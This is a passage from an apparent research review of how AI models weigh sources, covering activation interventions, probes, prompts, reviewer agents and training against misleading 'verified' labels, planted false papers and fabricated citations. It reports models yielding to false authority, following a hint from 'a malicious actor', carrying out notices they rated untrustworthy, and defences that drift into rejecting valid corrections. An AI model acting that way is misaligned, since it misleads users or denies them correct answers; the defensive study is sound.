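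Models may also recognise unreliability less precisely than the table suggests. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but gave both sources' exact scores only 54.5% of the time. It never identified equal records as equal. A model with only a rough idea of the records might give them less weight, though it doesn't need exact scores to prefer the better source.

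Qwen3.5-27B responded sensibly to whether reports were independent, even though it ignored another kind of evidence that it could identify just as easily. Its choices moved by 2.0 points when a report appeared twice, by 5.7 when a second speaker passed on the same observation, and by 58.7 when the second speaker had an independent observation.

### Adding and removing deference

To find out what happens between reading a source and answering, some researchers examine a model's internal activity. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many prompts that contain a "verified source" note, do the same for prompts without one, and subtract. The difference is an activation direction, a pattern that they can then add to the model's activity or remove from it. Removal uses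 the formula

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

where h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to a length of one, and α is the strength of the removal. When α is 1, nothing is left along that direction.

Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction for the verified source and another for the user who claimed to be an expert. The source and the user endorsed the same wrong answers. Kumar and Chopra then removed each direction in turn. The table shows the percentage-point change in wrong answers after each removal.

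| Model | Source direction removed: source's note | Source direction removed: user's claim | User direction removed: source's note | User direction removed: user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −65.9 | −46.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |

In the first three models, removing the source direction greatly reduced deference to the source, while removing the user direction had little effect on it. This supports the view that source deference and sycophancy are separate problems, and that fixing one may not fix the other. The separation isn't complete, since in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

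As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction for the model's usual role as an assistant, which they found by comparing its ordinary behaviour with its behaviour when playing other characters. Removing this direction changed wrong answers by less than three points in the first three models, but in OLMo-2 it reduced deference to the source by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did. They therefore could not separate source deference from OLMo-2's general behaviour as an assistant.

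The source and user directions are surprisingly alike, given how different their effects are. Their similarity was between 0.90 and 0.99 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder represents who endorsed it, though they did not isolate the two parts.

A more targeted intervention, which they call an attribution patch, used only what differed between the source and user prompts. They applied it to the matched prompts described earlier, in which the same claim came from "a verified expert source" or "the user". Adding the patch to the activations for the words that introduced the speaker and the claim, without changing any text, had these effects:

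| Model | Original gap between source and user | Source made more like a user | User made more like a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

The figures are percentage points of agreement with the wrong answer. Moving the source towards the user closed 55% to 61% of the gap. This result is stronger evidence than the removal experiments, because Kumar and Chopra fixed the patch's settings before testing it on 512 new questions, whereas they chose the removal layers that gave the largest effects. As with the matched prompts, part of the effect may come from the expert label.

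### Tone, transfer and exceptions

The remaining tests used a broader "authority direction", which represents the difference between prompts with a verified-source note, whether right or wrong, and prompts without one. Adding this direction to prompts without a note changed 59% of correct answers to wrong ones in OLMo-3.1, 33% in GPT-OSS, 19% in OLMo-2 and 16% in Qwen3.5. It isn't clear why the direction would lead models to the wrong answer, since it doesn't specify one. Any disruption could cause errors because each question had only two options, but adding random directions had almost no effect.

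Kumar and Chopra tested whether the authority direction merely represented emotional tone. They used a dictionary that rates words for pleasantness and intensity to find separate directions for tone. Removing the tone directions left Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong notes almost unchanged, at 40.6% compared with 39.8%, while removing the part of the authority direction unrelated to tone cut it to 5.0%. The other three models they tested showed the same pattern, so the label's mildly positive tone does not explain its influence. Frightened or angry wording in a source could still have a different effect.

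The direction came from trivia questions, but removing it also changed answers on other tasks. On questions about physical common sense, such as what an ice pick can pierce, removing the direction cut agreement with a wrong source from 57% to 5% in Qwen3.5 and by 15 to 23 points in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models. When the endorsement appeared in a block marked as a retrieved document, removing the narrower source direction reduced wrong answers by 23 to 31 points.

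Adding the authority direction also made some models give in more often to users who kept repeating a false premise. GPT-OSS gave in during 91% of these conversations, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5 during 63%, up from 45%. The changes in the other models were too small to be reliable. Some of the cases where GPT-OSS gave in may have been breakdowns, because in one published example it got stuck repeating itself and never gave a coherent correction.

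Gemma-4 is the main exception. It followed the "verified" notes about as readily as the other models, but removing the direction hardly changed how often it did so (58.7% before, 55.8% after). In Gemma-4, the direction tracked how strongly a note endorsed an answer but did not control whether the model accepted it.

Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources after the direction is removed, so removing it may make models distrust all sources rather than judge them better.

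### Does the model lose the right answer?

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) investigates whether a model that defers to an authority still represents the right answer internally. It uses medical exam questions and the same four ranks as Mammen and colleagues, from first-year student to board-certified physician. When a physician endorsed a wrong option, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Endorsements from lower ranks reduced accuracy less.

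The researchers used the logit lens, a method that estimates what answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In Gemma-2, the physician's endorsement had no measurable effect in the early layers. At layer 28, the probability of the right answer collapsed and the probability of the endorsed answer rose sharply. The switch happened at layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Qwen.

Joswin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to identify the correct option using prompts without an endorsement. On questions where the physician had changed Gemma-2's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after the switch, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers conclude that authority erases the correct answer from the model's internal representation.

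"Erases" may be too strong a word for what the endorsement does to Gemma-2's medical knowledge. Before the endorsement, the correct option was also the one the model was about to choose, so the probes may have learned to detect its upcoming answer instead of its medical knowledge. If so, their failure after the endorsement shows only that the model's answer had changed.

One of the researchers' examples also suggests that the model still had the relevant knowledge. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma-2 correctly reasoned that the patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate, with or without the physician's endorsement. After the endorsement, however, it chose the option in which bicarbonate was high. In another example, Qwen's medical reasoning did change. Without an endorsement, it correctly linked a baby's caramel-like smell to maple syrup urine disease, but when a physician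 endorsed the treatment for a different disorder, it attributed the smell to that disorder.

Joswin and colleagues also tried to transfer the endorsement's effect from one prompt to another. For each question, they subtracted the activations without the physician's endorsement from those with it, then added the difference to the activations for the prompt without it. Using each question's own difference reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers, while using the average difference across all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction.

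This seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's results, which relied on averaged directions. The number of options may explain part of the difference. The physician endorsed different letters among four options, so averaging would blur which one to choose. With two options, a general push away from the first answer is enough. The models also differed in size, and Joswin and colleagues tested adding the average to prompts, not removing it.

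*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reached a different conclusion, that models do not represent authority internally. It found that models agreed with incorrect opinions regardless of the user's stated expertise, and that "I believe" had more effect than "They believe". Joswin and colleagues point out that the study described levels of skill instead of recognised professional ranks, and often paired people with subjects outside their field. A self-described advanced programmer has little authority on biology, so the two results could both be right.

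### Signals for method and numbers

Pradhan and Goley used probes to examine how models represented the quality of an analyst's evidence in the four-source message threads. They trained each probe on one subject, such as customer retention, and tested it on another, such as disease prevalence. A probe that still works on a new subject is probably detecting something more general than the first subject's vocabulary.

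Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one type above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe distinguishes on a new subject | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B Think |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable from unsuitable methods | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Both models represented methodological style in a way that carried over between subjects, and this signal did not depend only on message length or the number of technical terms. The models had almost no comparable signal for whether the statistics were valid.

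When the models saw only the analyst's message, probes for valid statistics did transfer, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley argue that having several sources suppresses this signal. But their score for isolated messages counts a probe as successful even if it gets every case backwards. Probes trained on the health messages ranked the valid and impossible statistics in retention and marketing in exactly the wrong order. The probes may have detected features of the numbers, such as unusually small values, rather than a general idea of validity.

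The signal is also lost only when a probe trained on one subject is tested on another. Within the retention threads, a probe could still distinguish impossible from valid intervals almost perfectly in OLMo, even with four sources present. So the model represented the difference between the figures, but probing detected no general signal that one of them was invalid.

A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test its use, Pradhan and Goley applied causal tracing to Qwen. They added random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see how much of the original estimate returned:

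recovery = (restored estimate − noisy estimate) / (original estimate − noisy estimate)

A value of 1 means that restoring a layer recovered the full estimate. The description mattered most in the lower layers, and its influence then passed to the position where the model writes its answer. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical curves. The test measured only the first digit of the estimate and skipped the written reasoning, so it could miss a small discount or one the model applied later.

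The description of the analyst had much less effect when other sources agreed with the analyst. The researchers describe agreement as a gate that controls how much presentation matters. Part of this drop is inevitable, because if most sources give about 75%, changing the analyst's description can't move the estimate very far.

### Where the tendency might come from

Models may follow these sources because of the text they were trained on. Pradhan and Goley suggest that technical descriptions are a good guide to quality in published writing, and that published statistics are almost always consistent. A model would then have many chances to learn that a described method deserves trust, but few to learn that a confidence interval can be impossible. They did not test this explanation.

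Experimental evidence suggests that training can teach a model which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that made-up names stood for particular famous people. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always matched the questions and answers in the training data, while those with the second never did. They then trained the model on new statements, each with one of the tags, but no questions about them. The model learned more from statements with the tag that had been reliable.

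The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the preference from this training. A word such as "verified" might acquire its influence in a similar way. But the effect was small, and it concerned what a model learns during training, not whether it accepts claims on a page it reads. In one test, the model learned even more from statements with a new tag, which the researchers could not explain.

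Training on human preferences may be another cause. If people prefer answers that look rigorous, as Eriksson's readers preferred abstracts with an equation, rewarding those answers could teach models the same preference. Pradhan and Goley compared four versions of OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. The figures below show how much the analyst's influence on each version rose when the evidence was better, on their index from 0 to 1.

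| Training stage | Suitable over unsuitable method | Valid over impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Learning from preferences between answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, first version | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, second version | 0.61 | 0.06 |

OLMo already failed to discount impossible statistics before preference training, so that stage did not create the failure. The model was not tested before it learned from example answers, so the failure could have come from those examples or from the text it was first trained on. The comparison also does not cover deference to "verified" labels, which could have a different origin.

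The same table also shows the effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards models for answers that a program can check. Pradhan and Goley argue that this training teaches models to reason from the numbers they are given without verifying them. In OLMo, it improved the ability to distinguish between methods much more than between statistics. The training therefore failed to correct the weakness, but the small gain on statistics suggests that it did not cause it.

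*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tests a more direct route, in which training rewards a model for following suggestions. The researchers trained a very small model on artificial questions with hints from an informative source and a worthless one. They then rewarded it equally for choosing the hinted answer from either source, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. In theory, the best response to this reward multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by

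e^(R/β)

where R is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. With the researchers' values of 1 and 0.6, the odds rise about 5.3 times, enough to take an answer from a probability of 0.20 to 0.57. Training also altered the model's answers to questions without hints, so the measured effect was not exactly this large. But the model moved substantially towards the worthless source's answers, and further still towards the informative source's.

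The real models in the study behaved similarly. Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B moved slightly towards an answer even when the prompt attributed it to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". In some of the published reasoning, they treated the suggestion as an instruction, so some of their apparent trust may be obedience. The researchers say their artificial experiment does not establish why the real models behaved this way.

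Developers also train models to base answers on the documents they receive. Kumar and Chopra describe sources as something models are trained to trust, and such training could plausibly encourage a model to accept a document's claims without checking them, but they did not compare models with and without this training. One of their results suggests that it is not the whole explanation, because the "verified" endorsement was less persuasive inside a block marked as a retrieved document than in a note placed before the question. Training models to trust documents would seem likely to have the opposite effect.

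## Can instructions and added checks make agents more discerning?

Developers who build agents on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions, have a second model review its work, or connect it to tools and databases. Any of these might reduce the number of false claims an agent accepts. Telling the agent to believe nothing would do that too, but it would also make the agent reject true claims. A remedy makes an agent more discerning only if it lowers acceptance of false claims more than acceptance of true ones. The media-literacy games for people failed to do this.

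### Instructions to check the statistics

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions on their message threads, in which an analyst supports a figure with valid or impossible statistics and three other sources disagree. A general instruction told the model to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. A statistical instruction told it to check that each source's numbers were consistent and to flag any that weren't.

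The most detailed instruction was a checklist for the model to apply to each source: whether the reported precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded the known limit for that type of data, and whether the method suited the study. The model was to give less weight to any source that failed. Pradhan and Goley call the checklist deliberately unrealistic, because its writer has to know in advance what kinds of error to expect.

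The table shows the analyst's influence on the model's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first figure in each pair is for impossible statistics and the second is for valid ones.

| Model | No instruction | General | Statistical | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
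| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism. This fits the results for Sonnet, OLMo and GPT-5.4, where the statistical instruction reduced trust in valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts. In Opus, however, it reduced trust in impossible statistics by 0.24 and in valid ones by only 0.05.

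The conclusion doesn't hold for the checklist, which widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. In Opus, the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.39 and that of valid ones by 0.18. In GPT-5.4, they fell by 0.22 and 0.04. Both models became more sceptical overall, but also better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones.

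The disagreement is partly about what counts as selective. Pradhan and Goley call an instruction selective only if trust in impossible statistics falls while trust in valid ones rises, which is a stricter standard than whether the model separates the two better. Under it, any loss of trust in the valid analysis counts as a failure, but the experiment can't show that it is one because the threads have no true retention rate. With three sources against the analyst, an influence of 0.50 might be more sensible than 0.68.

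In Haiku, Qwen and OLMo, the gap widened instead because the checklist made the models trust valid statistics more. Qwen and OLMo also came to trust impossible statistics more. The analyst is the only source in the thread who describes any statistical work, so a list of statistical checks may draw attention to the analyst's message. A model that misses the flaw could then treat the analyst's work as having passed the checks.

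The checklist may have done more than the statistical instruction partly because it told models to act on what they found, not just to flag bad numbers. Flagging alone may achieve little, because the models sometimes raised a doubt and then ignored it. In one health thread, Opus noted that the correlation of 0.97 might come from overfitting, where a statistical model matches its own data too closely to be useful elsewhere. It then cited the same correlation as a reason to trust the analyst. Pradhan and Goley also found that turning on written reasoning in four models didn't make them better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones.

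### An instruction to change answers only for evidence

The checklist worked on flaws that a model could find in the text. A user who says "I'm a specialist" gives the model nothing like that to check, so it can only reconsider the question. Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction for this situation, called evidence-gated revision. If the user only insists, claims expertise or says that others agree, the agent should re-check its answer and change it only if the check supports doing so. If the user offers a specific argument or fact, the agent should rework the problem with it. If the user gives no reason, the agent should ask for one.

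The researchers compared this instruction with an ordinary prompt and with a one-line warning not to simply agree with the user. They tested three models. The table shows how often each model adopted the user's answer, first when the user was wrong and then when the user was right.

| Model and type of pressure | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Evidence-gated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, claimed authority | 97% / 99% | 79% / 97% | 11% / 38% |
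| Llama 3.3 70B, citation | 96% / 98% | 89% / 94% | 70% / 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna, claimed authority | 7% / 61% | 4% / 49% | 1% / 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna, citation | 14% / 67% | 11% / 66% | 4% / 50% |
| Ministral 3 3B, claimed authority | 62% / 88% | 65% / 85% | 78% / 87% |
| Ministral 3 3B, citation | 74% / 86% | 79% / 84% | 80% / 82% |

With the evidence-gated instruction, Llama gave way to far fewer wrong users who claimed authority, but it also rejected most of the right ones. It distinguished right from wrong users about as well with this instruction (d′ = 0.93) as with the simple warning (d′ = 0.98). The instruction mainly made Llama more reluctant to give way, moving c from −1.28 to +0.77.

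Whether that reluctance is useful depends on how often users are right. If accepting a wrong correction is as bad as rejecting a valid one, Llama makes fewer mistakes with the evidence-gated instruction than with the ordinary prompt as long as fewer than about 59% of the users who dispute its answers are right. GPT-6 Luna had much less to gain because it seldom gave way to wrong users. If equal numbers of right and wrong users claimed authority, the instruction would make it reject nearly five valid corrections for every mistake it avoided.

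The best result came from Llama under citation pressure. The share of wrong users it gave way to fell by 26 points, while the share of right users it gave way to fell only slightly. Citation pressure was the only type on which the instruction reliably produced a higher d′ than the warning. Since only the right users cited real textbooks, Llama may have started using whether it recognised the title as a clue, which it had hardly done under the ordinary prompt.

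Ministral 3B became worse at judging claims of authority. It gave way to more users who were wrong than before, and to about as many who were right. The instruction has several conditions and an exception, and a model this small may not have been able to apply them.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the instruction hurts users who were right. The instruction tells the agent to ask for reasons, but the simulated user never answered such questions. A real user with a valid correction could have explained it, and the agent might then have accepted it.

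Other ways of making models reconsider their answers have had similar side effects. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), cited by Basta and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning and reflection reduced harmful answer changes only by also blocking valid corrections.

### A rule for weighing sources

An agent that must choose between two conflicting sources can't improve its score by distrusting both. The swap test that Zhang and colleagues used has this advantage, because distrusting every source would not make a model's choices follow the sources' track records.

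The researchers ran the test on three Qwen models with five versions of each of their 500 scenarios. The first was the original, and the second added irrelevant text to show whether a longer prompt alone changed the results. The third restated the relevant facts in prose, including each source's record, and the fourth arranged the same facts in a ledger organised by source. The fifth added a general rule for weighing evidence, without indicating which answer to choose. The table gives the swap effect in percentage points.

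| Version of the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts arranged in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger plus weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating facts the models had already read made both 27B models respond to them, and the rule had an even larger effect. Arranging the facts in a ledger barely changed how much the models used the records.

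The swap effect can be converted into a more familiar figure. If a model always picks one of the two claims, it backs the source with the better record in this share of cases:

share = (1 + swap effect / 100) / 2

For Qwen3.5-27B, this rises from 51% with the original prompt to 82% with the rule. If the sources are as reliable as their records suggest (seven and four correct reports out of eight), the model's expected accuracy on such disputes rises from about 50% to 74%.

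The added material also made the 27B models less sensitive to the order of the reports. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of order fell from 41.8 points to 6.6 when the prompt restated the facts. But irrelevant text alone reduced it to 16.0, so much of the improvement did not depend on the facts. Researchers who test a new instruction without an irrelevant-text control could easily overestimate its effect.

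The 9B model's choices did not depend on the records in any version, but the rule made them more sensitive to whether reports came from independent observations. That effect rose from 36.2 points with the ledger to 58.2 with the rule. As with the statistical checklist and evidence-gated revision, the effect of the same instruction differed considerably between models.

The rule could also have drawbacks that the swap test doesn't measure. With it, Qwen3.5-27B gave 11.8 points less weight to when the reported events happened than it did with the ledger alone, though still more than with the original prompt. An agent that follows a reliable source too closely might miss a recent change. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the dispute.

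The main obstacle to using this method on the web is that somebody has to supply each source's record of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues could do this because they had invented the records. An agent that finds a museum's closing time on a travel blog has no list of the blog's last eight claims with the errors marked.

### Checking a research report

The false papers about chemistry software and similar subjects were harder to deal with because they contained no invalid statistic and came with no track record. Zhu and colleagues tested two defences against them.

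The first was a prompt added to the user's question. It told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified and to use an important claim as fact only if it came from a primary source or from independent, reliable ones. It also told the agent to leave out or qualify weakly supported claims.

The other defence was to have the same model review the report after the agent had finished. The reviewer picked out the claims that mattered to the report's conclusions and ran its own searches for evidence on each. It kept the claims it judged supported, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest.

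The researchers tested the defences with the DeerFlow harness and three models, using papers attributed to high-authority institutions. These are the lowest and highest rates at which the three models adopted the false conclusion:

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Prompt before research | 37% to 57% |
| Review after research | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

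The prompt and the review each helped every model, but by very different amounts. Combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Intern-S1-Pro adopted the false conclusion in 76% of reports with neither defence, 57% with the prompt, 58% with the review and 62% with both. With 100 tasks, the difference between 57% and 62% is five reports and could easily be chance, but it is clearer that adding the review to the prompt did not help this model.

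Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reviewer found the planted documents again and accepted them. The researchers had deliberately let it search the same material as the original agent. A reviewer checking whether Gaussian 23 has a new keyword will naturally search for that keyword, and the planted papers closely match that search.

Finding support for a claim is poor evidence that it is true when planted pages also support false claims. Suppose that a reviewer finds support for 90% of true claims and, on a clean web, for 10% of false ones. Finding support then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.50 to 0.90. If planted pages let the reviewer find support for 80% of false claims too, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1 and the probability should rise only to 0.53. A reviewer that doesn't know about the planted pages would still raise it to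 0.90, which is far too confident.

Such a review can also introduce errors into a correct report. If the first agent wrote that no such keyword exists, the reviewer might find the planted paper, believe it, and change the report to say that the keyword does exist. Using the same model for both jobs increases the risk, because the reviewer is likely to accept any document that the first agent accepted.

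These tests counted only false conclusions, so they don't show how many true claims the defences removed. An agent that deleted every surprising finding would have scored perfectly. The prompt's preference for primary or independent sources is reasonable, but a new result often has a single source. Researchers could measure this loss by adding genuine but obscure papers to the search results and counting how many the agent discards.

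### Evidence from outside the page

An instruction can get a model to use information it was neglecting, such as a sample size or a source's record, but it can't supply information the model lacks. To reject a well-written paper about a software feature that doesn't exist, an agent needs evidence that the paper's author couldn't have fabricated.

The method Zhu and colleagues used to confirm that their conclusions were false is a good model for such a check. They accepted absence as proof that something didn't exist only when they had looked in a record that ought to be complete, so an unsuccessful web search was not enough. For a software keyword, that record could be the official manual for the version in question. If an agent did the same, the number of planted papers elsewhere would not affect the result.

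A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop asking large language models to verify large language*, proposes using ordinary software for many of these checks before any model judges the evidence. The software would check whether each cited reference exists, compare the document's origin with registries, signatures and logs, and apply rules about retracted or out-of-date sources. A model would then judge only whether the cited passage supports the claim, and people would review decisions with serious consequences.

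Software checks are attractive because they apply the same test to every document. In Pradhan and Goley's study, models acting as reviewers criticised even sound analyses, but a few lines of code could calculate the narrowest confidence interval possible for 2,400 accounts and flag only the analysis that reported a narrower one.

Looking up the textbooks would have worked perfectly in Basta and colleagues' citation test, but it would be less reliable with real users, who can cite a famous textbook for something it doesn't contain. A rule that rejected every claim with a bad reference would have rejected the true claims to which Khurana and colleagues attached fabricated citations. An agent has good reason to ignore a reference it can't find, but the claim may have other support.

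Checks on origin have a similar limit. A digital signature can prove that a page came from the museum and that nobody has altered it. This would help against the impostors that Khan and colleagues warn about, but it wouldn't show that the hours are out of date because an employee forgot to replace the winter schedule.

A label that gives only the type of source may add little. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested already preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals, but they lost that preference when the same table appeared twice. A label showing that two pages came from the same original would address that weakness more directly and help an agent avoid counting copies as independent corroboration.

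Reliability scores could help with sources whose names the model doesn't recognize. A developer can show the score to the agent or use it to filter pages before the agent sees them. Showing the agent the score may not be enough, since the small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* barely adjusted to a source's stated accuracy, and the larger models Zhang and colleagues tested made little use of it without a rule.

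Filtering doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and Yao and colleagues' models answered more accurately when they read only the pages they had rated most authoritative. But a filter also removes good pages. Suppose that 80 of 100 pages are accurate, and a filter keeps 70% of those and 20% of the others. The agent then reads 56 accurate pages and 4 inaccurate ones, so the accurate share rises from 80% to 93%, but 24 accurate pages are lost. The remaining pages probably contain the same facts if the subject is popular, but if it is obscure, the filter may have removed the only page with the answer.

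The best results on both true and false claims came from experiments that gave the agent a trusted record, such as the verification line in Basta and colleagues' customer-support test. Developers can build such a record for a company's accounts, but nobody maintains one for most of what an agent looks up. An agent that relies on a record will also repeat any mistakes in it.

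## Can better judgement of sources be trained into a model?

Instructions and outside checks leave the model unchanged. Removing an activation direction, as Kumar and Chopra did, changes the model, but the effect on its use of correct sources is untested. A developer who can retrain a model can also show it many claims from many sources and reward it for accepting true claims and rejecting false ones. What the model learns depends on which cues accompany the true and false claims.

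Suppose a developer trains the agent on pages about four museums. The agent has memorized a 6 p.m. closing time for each museum, but the pages list 5 p.m.

| Page | Is 5 p.m. right? | Marked "verified"? | Date on the notice | Answer to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | This month | 5 p.m. |
| B | Yes | No | This month | 5 p.m. |
| C | No | Yes | Three years ago | 6 p.m. |
| D | No | No | Three years ago | 6 p.m. |

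An agent trained only on pages B and C can get every answer right by rejecting anything marked "verified", and one trained only on A and D can do so by believing the label. Neither shortcut works on all four pages, because the label appears on one true claim and one false one. The agent can still tell them apart by their dates, so it has a reason to read the dates. If the dates were all the same, the agent could only guess or memorise the four museums.

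Training on equal numbers of the four kinds of page would teach the agent to ignore the label, which goes too far if the label carries some information on the real web. In the earlier example, it appeared on 90% of accurate pages and 60% of inaccurate ones. A developer can instead include all four kinds of page in those proportions. An agent that learned them well would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 1.5 when it saw the label (90% divided by 60%) and by 0.25 when the label was missing (10% divided by 40%). The label may still deserve less weight than this because it is so easy to copy.

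The overall share of true claims in the training data also matters, because the agent learns from it how readily to accept claims. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025), models trained on one ratio of good to bad context did worse when the ratio changed, sometimes worse than models without that training.

### Learning when to give way

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, applied a similar idea to arguments between models. They had two small models discuss trivia questions. One tried to persuade the other using logic, emotion or claims of credibility, and the other gave both an accepting and a resistant reply. Continuing from each reply produced a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned further down its branch:

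score of a reply = its own point + total score of the replies that follow it

The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. They balanced cases in which the model should resist against cases in which it should give way, and for comparison trained other versions on only one kind. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Adopted a right answer when corrected | Accepted misinformation in Farm |
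|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

Farm, described earlier, contains only persuasive messages for false claims, so the version trained only to resist persuasion looks best on it. But that version had almost stopped accepting corrections (middle columns), and in some training runs it also learned to refuse to answer questions. Balanced training raised d′ from about 0.4 to 1.3, if every lost answer counts as acceptance of the false claim, and moved c only from about −0.1 to +0.2.

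To find out how a balanced model decided when to change its answer, the researchers tried to predict the choices of Llama 3.1 8B. They could predict 96% of them using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had therefore learned to judge the message instead of the speaker. This works for trivia, where a model often recognises the right answer when it sees it, but it would help much less with facts too recent for the model to know, such as a museum's new opening hours.

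In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to weigh each source by its credibility. They labelled the documents in about 15,000 training examples as high, medium or low in credibility. GPT-3.5 then wrote explanations that used these labels to reach each example's known answer, and the researchers trained the models on those explanations.

In one test, 75% of the news articles supplied with each question were fake. The ordinary Mistral 7B answered 32% of the questions correctly when given the credibility marks, while the trained version answered 61%. The marks in the training data reflected only how well a document matched the question, but the models could also use marks based on a document's age or source.

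Some of the gain came from general practice at answering questions from documents. Llama 2 7B scored 21% on the fake-news test with credibility marks but no training, 38% after training on the same examples without marks, and 44% after the full training. The marks made a bigger difference on questions with outdated documents, where the same three versions scored 49%, 59% and 83%. The researchers supplied all the marks, so the models learned only to use credibility judgements made for them.

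### The same question with good and bad hints

More recent work is closer to the four-page example. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called SCOPE. It uses questions that a model answers correctly until a misleading hint is added. For each question, SCOPE trains the model to prefer its own right response over its wrong one, whether the question comes with the misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant text or no added text.

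On 1,000 separate questions, SCOPE cut the share of right answers that a misleading hint overturned from 35.0% to 16.3% in Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy did not fall in any of the other three situations. Training Llama on misleading hints alone made it slightly better at resisting them, but its accuracy with correct hints collapsed. The museum agent that saw only pages B and C is an example of this problem. The method also required the four versions of each question to match, and it was much less effective when trained on unmatched or randomly paired examples.

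One gap in the training is that it never required the model to learn a new fact from a good hint. The model could already answer most of the questions alone, so ignoring every hint would have led to the preferred response in all four situations. The evidence that it could still learn from good hints comes from the test questions, which included some it couldn't answer without help.

The hints were probably more persuasive than a simple "verified" note. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 12.9% of its right answers after the hints, compared with 0.6% after Kumar and Chopra's note.

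### From answers to actions

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle notices that ask for something, such as a payment, a password or a calendar change. They started from another case of models acting against their own judgement. Five models rated the credibility of false notices, and a user then asked them to carry the notices out. Each model carried out between 27% and 99% of the notices it had just rated untrustworthy.

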